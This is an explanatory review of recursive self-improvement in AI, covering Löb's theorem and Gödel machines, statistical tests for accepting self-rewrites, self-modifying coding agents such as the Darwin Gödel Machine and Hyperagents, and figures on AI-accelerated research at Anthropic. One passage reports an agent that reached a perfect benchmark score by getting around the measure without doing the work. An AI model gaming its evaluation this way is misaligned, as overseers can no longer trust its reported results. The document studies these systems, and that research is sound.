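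The limit comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □P stand for "the system can prove P". It would be natural for a system to trust its own proofs, which means accepting □P → P ("if I can prove P, then P is true") for every P. Löb showed that a system with enough arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P itself. The argument starts by assuming that the system has proved □P → P. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, and the system can then reason as follows:

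1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L. □L is also provable, because the system can check its own proof of L. Together these give a proof of P, so □L → □P.
2. By assumption, □P → P. Combining this with step 1 gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, □L holds, and step 2 gives P.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, a system that could prove that its own proofs of P are trustworthy could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy.

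Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The agent can't predict each of the successor's actions, but it would like to reason that they will all achieve the goal because the successor will have proved that they do. For this, the agent must prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) for every statement P of the form "this action achieves the goal". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for the actions that it can already prove will achieve the goal. It would have to work out the successor's decisions in advance, so there would be little point in building a smarter one.

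One way around this is to give the first agent a stronger logic, with an extra axiom that everything provable in the successor's logic is true. Each successor must then have a weaker logic than its maker. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, they run out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, but considered them only partial solutions.

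The obstacle limits which rewrites the machine can approve. It does not contradict the Global Optimality Theorem, which is about rewrites the machine has made. People can accept that theorem from outside, without the machine having to prove that its own logic is sound. The toy machine can replace its loop with a formula without trusting future proofs, because step 1 shows directly that the formula is right.

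Changes to the proof searcher are harder to justify. MIRI researchers later considered a Gödel machine choosing between two successors whose proof searchers differ only slightly. To prefer the modified successor, the machine has to prove that this successor's future rewrites will be at least as good as the other's. The natural argument is that the new searcher will have proved those rewrites useful, but Löb's theorem prevents the machine from relying on that argument.

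Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. That seems right if the saved time goes to the problem solver. If the benefit is that the next rewrite comes sooner, the machine must also show that making that rewrite sooner is better, which again depends on trusting a proof it has not yet found. The obstacle therefore most affects the step that would make self-improvement recursive, in which a better searcher finds better rewrites. Limits on memory and time don't remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for provers with limited resources.

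The most common reply is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without having □P → P as a theorem. Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would approve of similar successors. The paper outlines some results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning particular facts.

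Schmidhuber also describes a Gödel machine for unreliable hardware, where statements hold only with some probability. This alone may not answer the objection, because the machine still needs a formal proof that switching has higher expected utility, and that proof can still depend on the soundness of later proofs. The probabilistic reply is more convincing for agents that don't require proofs, but those agents lack the rule that defines a Gödel machine.

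### Attempts to build one

In 2011 and 2012, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published two papers on implementing the design. The papers dealt mainly with groundwork, such as how a running program can inspect and change its own state, and did not present a machine that had found useful rewrites for practical problems. In an outlook on the next 25 years of AI, titled *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) had earlier asked whether practical Gödel machines would start a runaway process of self-improvement about a century after Gödel's 1931 paper. He also warned that his historical timeline might reflect his own wish to see this happen.

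In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938), which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They construct a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine, so it can examine a change before making it. They prove that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine under a particular definition of equivalent rewrites, and so has the same optimality guarantee. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether any given change is an improvement. This doesn't rule out a Gödel machine, which only needs to prove that some changes are useful.

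Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor and describe some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings. The paper proposes complete introspection as a possible threshold for lasting self-improvement, by analogy with John von Neumann's idea that machines need a minimum complexity to build others as complex as themselves.

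For a system that rewrites itself, working out whether a change would help is probably harder than getting access to its own code or weights. The 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights could read and change most of them, but it needed test runs to find out what its edits did. A Gödel machine starts with a complete description of its initial program, and the hard part is proving that a change would help. The equivalence result does not make that proof any easier.

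### What stronger theorem provers change

Critics of the Gödel machine objected that AI could not prove difficult theorems without human help at important moments. In his answers to common questions, Schmidhuber replied that mathematicians already relied on automated search for major results such as the four-colour theorem. The objection is much weaker now, because in 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and computers checked every step of the proofs.

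A learned prover would also fit well into a Gödel machine. The checker accepts only valid steps, so the searcher can guess, make mistakes and use methods that nobody understands. A designer could replace the slow search through all proof techniques with a neural network, and the optimality theorem would still hold because it applies to any initial searcher.

This makes some rewrites much more feasible, especially those that produce the same outputs in less time. Suppose a machine could prove that a new matrix multiplication routine gives the same results as the old one in half the time. The proof would need accurate axioms for the code and the chips, but very little about the outside world, because almost any reasonable utility function favors doing the same work faster. A system that relied on such proofs could improve its own efficiency many times without a formal theory of its users. It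 would run out of improvements once its routines were close to the fastest possible for the same outputs.

Most changes that would make an AI system more capable also change its outputs. The usefulness of a new optimizer, source of training data or planning method depends on tasks and people outside the machine. Proofs in pure mathematics start from agreed definitions, but nobody has comparable axioms for a chatbot's users or the problems they will bring next year. AI could help write such axioms, and a proof checker could confirm what follows from them, but not that the axioms are true.

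The machine can also prove some facts about learning by running a computation, such as training two models on the same data with different optimizers and recording the losses as theorems. These theorems cover only those two runs, and a proof about future runs would need assumptions about how they resemble past ones. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, likewise see no conflict between formal proof and an uncertain environment, since the axioms can include probabilities. They think the practical difficulty is modeling a complex learning system correctly and then deriving a proof from that model.

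### Replacing the proof with a statistical test

Wu and colleagues' framework, SGM, accepts a change when a statistical test shows that it improves the score on a chosen measure. The designer sets a limit on the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, and the software divides this budget among the tests. One schedule with a limit of 5% allows an error probability of

5% / [k(k + 1)]

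on test number k. The first test may have an error probability of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. However many tests follow, the total never exceeds 5%. If each test is valid and the measure stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that the true score never falls.

This guarantee is much weaker than that of the Global Optimality Theorem. SGM compares a new version with the current one, not with everything that further search might produce, so it can accept a small improvement that blocks a larger one. It also covers only the average score, which may hide rare disasters. But it needs no formal description of the environment, only test cases representative of the intended use.

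It does need many of them. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues show that enough comparisons are

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the true improvement, α is the allowed error probability and β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. With β at 10%, detecting an improvement of one percentage point takes about 236,000 comparisons on the first test and 368,000 on the tenth. An improvement of ten points needs only a hundredth as many. More efficient tests can reduce these numbers, but as systems improve and the remaining gains shrink, the cost of confirming each one rises steeply.

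Wu and colleagues demonstrated SGM by training an image classifier. The software made three copies of the current model, trained them further with different step sizes, and tested the best copy as a candidate replacement on 25,000 random draws from a reserved pool of images. The first candidate raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, and SGM adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no improvement in the test, so SGM kept the earlier model. The demonstration shows that the procedure runs as intended, but two decisions are too few to show how often SGM makes mistakes. A simpler test with a 5% error limit would also have rejected the second candidate.

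A separate simulation tested rules for choosing the settings of a numerical calculation. A rule that accepted any change that looked better on eight trials adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM adopted no harmful changes and finished with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at the 5% significance level did just as well with fewer evaluations than SGM.

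*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared such rules on AI agents that change their own prompts, memory and workflow, but not their underlying language model. The experiments used two models and three sets of tasks covering reading comprehension and programming. Each run had 30 rounds of proposed changes and 200 tasks for testing them. The table averages the results over all six combinations of model and task set.

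| Rule for accepting changes | Final gain, in percentage points | Share of accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher test score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE, which limits errors for each change separately | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM with a Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% |
| SGM with a Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST, the researchers' own method | 24.8 | 2.8% |

One version of SGM never accepted a change, and the other accepted only three across all the runs. Part of the reason is that, by Wu and colleagues' formula, a change tested with 200 comparisons and an error limit of 2.5% has to look about 19 points better before the Hoeffding test accepts it.

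TRUST offers a weaker guarantee. In the experiment, it was set to keep the expected share of seriously harmful changes below 30% of those accepted, and it counted a change as seriously harmful only if it lowered the true score by ten points or more. The guarantee also relies on an assumption about how much reusing the same test tasks inflates the scores, and Gao and colleagues have no method for measuring this from the data. In practice, TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the limit allowed.

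The rule with no statistical protection finished within about a point of TRUST on average, although nearly half of the changes it accepted did not help. During the runs, however, agents under the unprotected rule lost an average of 5.0 points in their worst decline, compared with less than 0.1 under TRUST. Strict acceptance rules may therefore do more to prevent setbacks than to speed up improvement, at least in short runs where a bad change does little lasting harm.

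Statistical versions also have a larger fixed part than the original design. A Gödel machine may replace its own proof searcher, but in SGM no candidate rewrite may alter the evaluator, the access to test data, the code for the test or the record of the error budget. Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for any change to these parts, because passing a test under the old rules is no evidence that new rules are sound. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after Schmidhuber's design, relies on benchmark scores and uses neither proofs nor an error budget.

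## Coding agents that rewrite their own code and test the result

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it work on software. This program, called a scaffold or harness, turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test, and returns the results to the model. The harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own harness as it would any other software. Such an edit changes how the model works on a task but doesn't change the model's weights.

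### A program that improves improvers

An early version of this idea appeared in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). STOP starts with a short program, the improver, that uses a language model to write better versions of other programs. Finding a good improver is an optimization problem too, so the improver can also work on its own code. In round t, the new improver is

I(t) = I(t−1) applied to its own code, using û and L,

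where L is the language model and û is a score for how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to ordinary tasks. A self-training optimizer does much the same, but with numerical parameters instead of program code and gradients instead of a language model's suggestions.

People chose L and û, which stayed the same from round to round. The researchers expected an improver that did well on ordinary tasks to also be good at improving itself. Several later systems rely on a similar assumption, but some newer results are evidence against it.

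### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied self-modification to a whole coding agent. Their starting agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting whole files. The system, known as DGM, then repeats a cycle:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
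2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the best versions in one of the two experiments went on to a total of 200.
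5. The software adds the new version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in six programming languages. Both use automatic tests to check the agent's code.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children).

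For example, a version that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A version that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be picked. This keeps the search from concentrating on the current best version. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best final agent scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

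The agent could change its prompts, its tools and its workflow, such as how many attempts it makes and when it calls a language model again. It could not change the o1 diagnosis step, the benchmarks, the archive, the rule for picking parents or the weights of any language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that an agent that writes Python could in principle rewrite a training script and train a new model, but they left this for later because of the computing power it would require.

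### Scores, cost and transfer

After 80 rounds, each producing one new version, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

Most of the changes the researchers describe are ones a human developer might make. The agent changed its editing tool to show only certain lines and replace a particular piece of text, where the original could only overwrite the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. The final SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, but worse than the leading closed agents.

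Part of the measured gain came from luck in the selection. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. A drop like this is expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores. If each of 80 versions had a 40% chance of solving any given task, the highest score on 60 tasks would typically be about 55%.

The researchers also ran the starting agent and the best agent with other language models, without further self-modification. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

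| Benchmark | Language model | Starting agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the run | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the run | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench, the improved harness helped all three models. On Polyglot, it helped o3-mini a lot but raised the two Claude models' scores by just over one point. The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than the final agent with o3-mini, so 80 rounds of self-modification improved the score less than switching models did.

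The harness from each run also worked on tasks outside that run. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, and the agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. Another run used only Python tasks, and its best agent did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a run that used all of them.

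### Whether later versions were better at improving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system with some parts removed to find out which ones mattered. One variant always picks the highest-scoring version as the parent. This imitates SICA, a 2025 system in which, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent edits its own codebase.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New versions that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
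|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, latest working version is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Highest-scoring version is the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. A single bad change could hold back every later version, because there was no earlier version to return to.

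The second row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that variant, the starting agent wrote all the changes, so better versions accumulated but never wrote changes themselves. The complete system scored 10 to 11 points higher, and more of its new versions worked. This suggests that later versions were better at modifying code like their own, which is plausible because a more precise editing tool also helps with that task.

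The evidence is limited. On Polyglot, the difference is five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result seems stable, but the researchers report no repeated runs of the variants. The complete system also cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, against about $10,000 for the variant in the second row, which might have narrowed the gap a little with the same budget. The comparison doesn't show whether the ability to improve kept growing over the 80 rounds or rose once and then levelled off.

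Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a higher coding score is a sign that an agent is better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. Two later projects tested this assumption.

### What tests give up compared with proofs

A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite will help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider this impossible in practice for a coding agent, because the effect of a change depends on details of the language model that nobody can state as axioms. For example, a testing tool built for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Running the new version on some tasks tests the change without any axioms.

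Tests are also enough here because a bad change wastes only the work of making and testing one version. DGM changes copies, keeps the originals and can repeat the same tasks from the same starting point, whereas a Gödel machine gets only one run. An agent that rewrote itself while doing real work would lose much of this protection.

The main loss is that a test score covers only the tasks in the test. A new version may be worse at everything else, and the procedure would not reveal it. A score can also rise for the wrong reason. In one DGM experiment, an agent got a perfect score by getting around the measure without doing the work. DGM also has no error budget like SGM's, so it gives no statistical assurance that its best version is really better than an earlier one. A benchmark score measures only a version's current performance, whereas the Gödel machine's target theorem also takes later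 rewrites into account.

### Judging a version by its descendants

A group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, which includes Schmidhuber, tried to recover some of this long-term view in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026). They found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will become. The score-based measures that DGM and SICA use had a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.44 with the descendants' performance.

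Their system, HGM, instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group they call a clade:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 15 of 60 each, while agent B passes 24 and its three children pass 33 each. A has the higher score, but A and its children together pass only 31% of their tests, compared with 51% for B and its children, so HGM is more likely to pick B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so agents with few test results also have a chance of being picked. HGM's estimate correlated with the descendants' eventual performance at 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other.

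HGM also saves computation by running one test at a time. After each result, it decides whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, and it can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing. With GPT-5 mini as its language model, HGM's best agent reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 50% and 53.33% for the two older methods, and HGM needed 2.38 times less processor time. With the larger GPT-5, the same harness matched the best human-designed agents that had officially checked results on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

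Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to each clade's true potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each self-modification uses the same amount of resources and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none. HGM only estimates this potential, so the theorem supports using the measure but does not give HGM the Gödel machine's guarantee.

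A clade may also be strong because the parent passed on good code to its children, not because the parent was good at changing code. Separating these two explanations takes a different experiment.

Other successors keep the same basic loop but search differently. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a judge to compare versions before their tests have finished. It also describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combines changes from different branches of the family tree.

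### Making the improvement procedure editable

In DGM, people wrote the diagnosis step, and the agent could not change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can change any part of the program, including itself. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify the code and access to earlier versions and their results. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), an earlier system called Gödel Agent also had an editable improvement procedure.

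The hyperagent system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, roughly as much as DGM had, even though it had no diagnosis step written for coding. In a joint run of 100 rounds, the researchers also had the agent predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and design reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians of five runs on new tasks, and those for the paper predictions range from 0 to 1.

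| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM with a diagnosis step that people adapted to the tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every change | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement was only learning how to submit an answer. Hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. But Hyperagents clearly beat the variant in which the original meta agent made every change, which suggests that the meta agents had become better at making changes.

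Another experiment measured this ability directly. The researchers took evolved programs from the paper and robot runs and gave them the new task of building an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent, let it produce 50 new versions and recorded how much the best one improved on the first. They also transferred the two parts separately.

| What they transferred | Median improvement | Range over five runs |
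|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so inherited task code cannot explain it. Agents from the adapted DGM showed no improvement in the same test. These results are the clearest evidence so far that a coding agent can become better at improving agents by rewriting itself, and that this skill carries over to a new subject. They also count against the assumption that doing well at tasks is enough to make an agent good at improving agents, at least outside coding.

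Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the skill to features the meta agents had added to themselves, mainly records of past scores and a memory for notes. In one run, the notes recorded that a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers and cut its accuracy to 52%. The meta agent then wrote stricter criteria for the next version.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero on olympiad grading too, again because of the format of its answers, so a meta agent that reliably fixed such problems would produce much of the improvement. In a longer test of 200 rounds, where the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred programs reached 0.64 and programs that started from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier self-improvement thus gave the system a head start but had little effect on its final score, as in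 the step-size example in the first section.

Hyperagents got better at improving, but progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reserve the term "strong" recursive self-improvement for systems that get better at improving, in a loop that could continue without limit. They find that no deployed system has convincingly achieved this.

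In a side experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system rewrite its rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. It repeatedly produced variants of a standard method that favours parents with high scores and parents that have rarely been tried. The average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign yet that the system can design a better search than people can.

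### Letting the evaluator change as well

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) made part of the evaluation editable by evolving AI reviewers alongside the agents whose work they judge. The system divides the search into periods. In each period, one frozen reviewer scores all the work while new reviewers compete to replace it. A new reviewer takes over only if it does better than the current one on a fixed set of examples that people have labelled or that have a known answer. The system then deletes all the old reviewer's scores, since they are no longer comparable.

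The fixed examples keep the standard from drifting far. If every reviewer's measured score on those examples is within η of its true score, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the reviewer before it. Work that the old reviewer accepted can also be used to test the next one. In one experiment, this corrected a bias and produced a reviewer that was as strict with AI-written papers as with human-written ones.

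The researchers tested the system on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary tests still checked the code, and the reviewer gave an additional score. For comparison, they ran a combination of HGM and hyperagents without the evolving reviewer. In both searches, the agents that solved the coding tasks ran at low reasoning effort, while the meta agents that rewrote the program ran at high effort. The researchers then tried the resulting coding agents at higher effort settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

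| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness | HGM with hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

The evolving reviewer seems to have helped, but its seven-point lead may come from only two tasks. All the scores in the last two columns are multiples of 1/28, so the test set may have just 28 tasks. On Polyglot, with a different model, the lead was smaller (71.7% against 69.9%), though the search used fewer tokens.

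The case for an evolving reviewer is stronger where no automatic test exists. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, a panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of papers from the evolved writers and 21.8% from the baseline. The judges were language models too, so the higher acceptance rate may not mean that the science was better.

Each successor has moved more of the system inside the loop, as the next table shows.

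| Component | DGM | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Fixed diagnosis, editable coding agent | Editable | Editable |
| Rule for picking parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in a side experiment | Fixed |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | AI reviewers evolve, reference examples fixed |
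| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

All three systems leave the language model unchanged, and the DeepSWE results suggest that this limits their gains. The evolved harnesses helped most at low effort. At high effort, one did slightly worse than the standard harness and the other did less than three points better. A better harness can improve a model's performance, but there is less to gain when the model already works well without it. The research agents at AI laboratories can go further because they also work on training new models.

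## AI that speeds up the making of its successors

A language model can speed up AI development without changing its own weights, harness or training procedure. It writes code or runs experiments, people decide what to keep, and a later training run produces a new model. This process is still recursive if each new model is more useful than the last in making its successor.

### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

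AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to search for better programs. It resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the programs it evolves are solutions to a user's problem and not versions of the agent. The user describes the problem and provides a first program, typically a naive one, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). The user usually also writes the evaluator, the code that scores each attempt, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows:

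1. The software draws earlier programs and prompts from its stores.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The software compiles each new program and runs the evaluator on it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, which the software keeps varied so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels (low-level routines that run directly on a chip) among AlphaEvolve's uses. Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

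This is a feedback loop, since Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models and AlphaEvolve can run on those. But a training run that takes 1% less time still produces the same model. The saving makes the next AlphaEvolve better only if Google uses the saved time for more training or experiments, and 1% more computing helps very little. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that improving the next version of AlphaEvolve this way takes months.

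The automated cycle also depends on substantial human work. In the mathematical projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A kernel is easy to score because software can check its output and time it in seconds. But scoring a new training method for a large model could take a whole training run per candidate.

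### DiscoRL and a learned rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. The usual methods use hand-written formulas to turn the agent's experience into something it can learn from, such as an estimate of future reward. DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and others at DeepMind published in 2025, replaces these formulas with a learned rule.

The idea had worked on a smaller scale before. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues meta-trained a rule that determined both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Meta-training produced an alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward that most hand-designed methods use. Although the rule was meta-trained only in toy environments, it could also train agents to play Atari games reasonably well.

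DiscoRL's procedure works roughly like this:

1. Many agents play games in parallel. Each outputs its choice of action along with extra predictions that have no preset meaning.
2. The learned rule, which is a neural network, takes in the record of play and outputs targets for the actions and predictions.
3. An ordinary optimizer moves each agent's weights towards the targets.
4. The software measures how much reward the updated agents earn and works out how to change the rule so that agents trained with it earn more.
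5. New agents replace the old ones after a set number of steps, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as experienced players.

DeepMind calls the result an update rule, but it does a different job from a learned optimizer such as VeLO. The rule determines what the agent should learn, and a hand-designed optimizer still changes the weights.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that the released version, Disco103, matched or beat human-designed methods on Atari, ProcGen and the survival game Crafter. It also raises the question of how such a rule performs when an agent has a teammate that is also learning, since each one's progress changes the problem for the other. Discovering an earlier version took about 600 million steps of experience on each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in total, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same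 procedure with 32 smaller agents and only 225 million steps.

DiscoRL does not use the learning rule it discovers to get better at discovering rules. Its agents get better at games, which does not make them better at discovering learning rules, and the researchers freeze the rule before testing it on new agents. To make the process self-improving, someone would have to use the rule to train a system that finds better rules. DiscoRL is therefore strong evidence that machines can discover training methods as good as human ones, but it does not test whether one such discovery helps produce the next.

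### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL each improved one component of AI training. The leading laboratories now use agents across most of their research, and in 2026 they began to publish figures on the effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is one of the most detailed accounts. By May, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

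In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. The meaning of that estimate depends on how respondents understood the question. Taken literally, it implies that AI was as useful as having every employee think, write and attend meetings at four times the normal speed, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls very unlikely. Anthropic also expects that the real gain was somewhat smaller, partly because software developers in METR's research overestimated their gains from AI.

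Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to make the same training code, for a small AI model, run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training runs. The improvement between models is more informative, but it was measured on a task with a fixed goal and a quick, automatic score.

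Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. A company that always followed Claude's advice might therefore lose more good decisions than it gained, unless it could tell in advance which of its researchers' decisions were bad.

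In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor baseline and the ideal result in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys.

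### METR's estimate that progress has doubled

Staff can produce much more code without the resulting models improving any faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. The public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

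The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

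Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore check the estimate of the pace better than the estimate of how much AI contributes to it.

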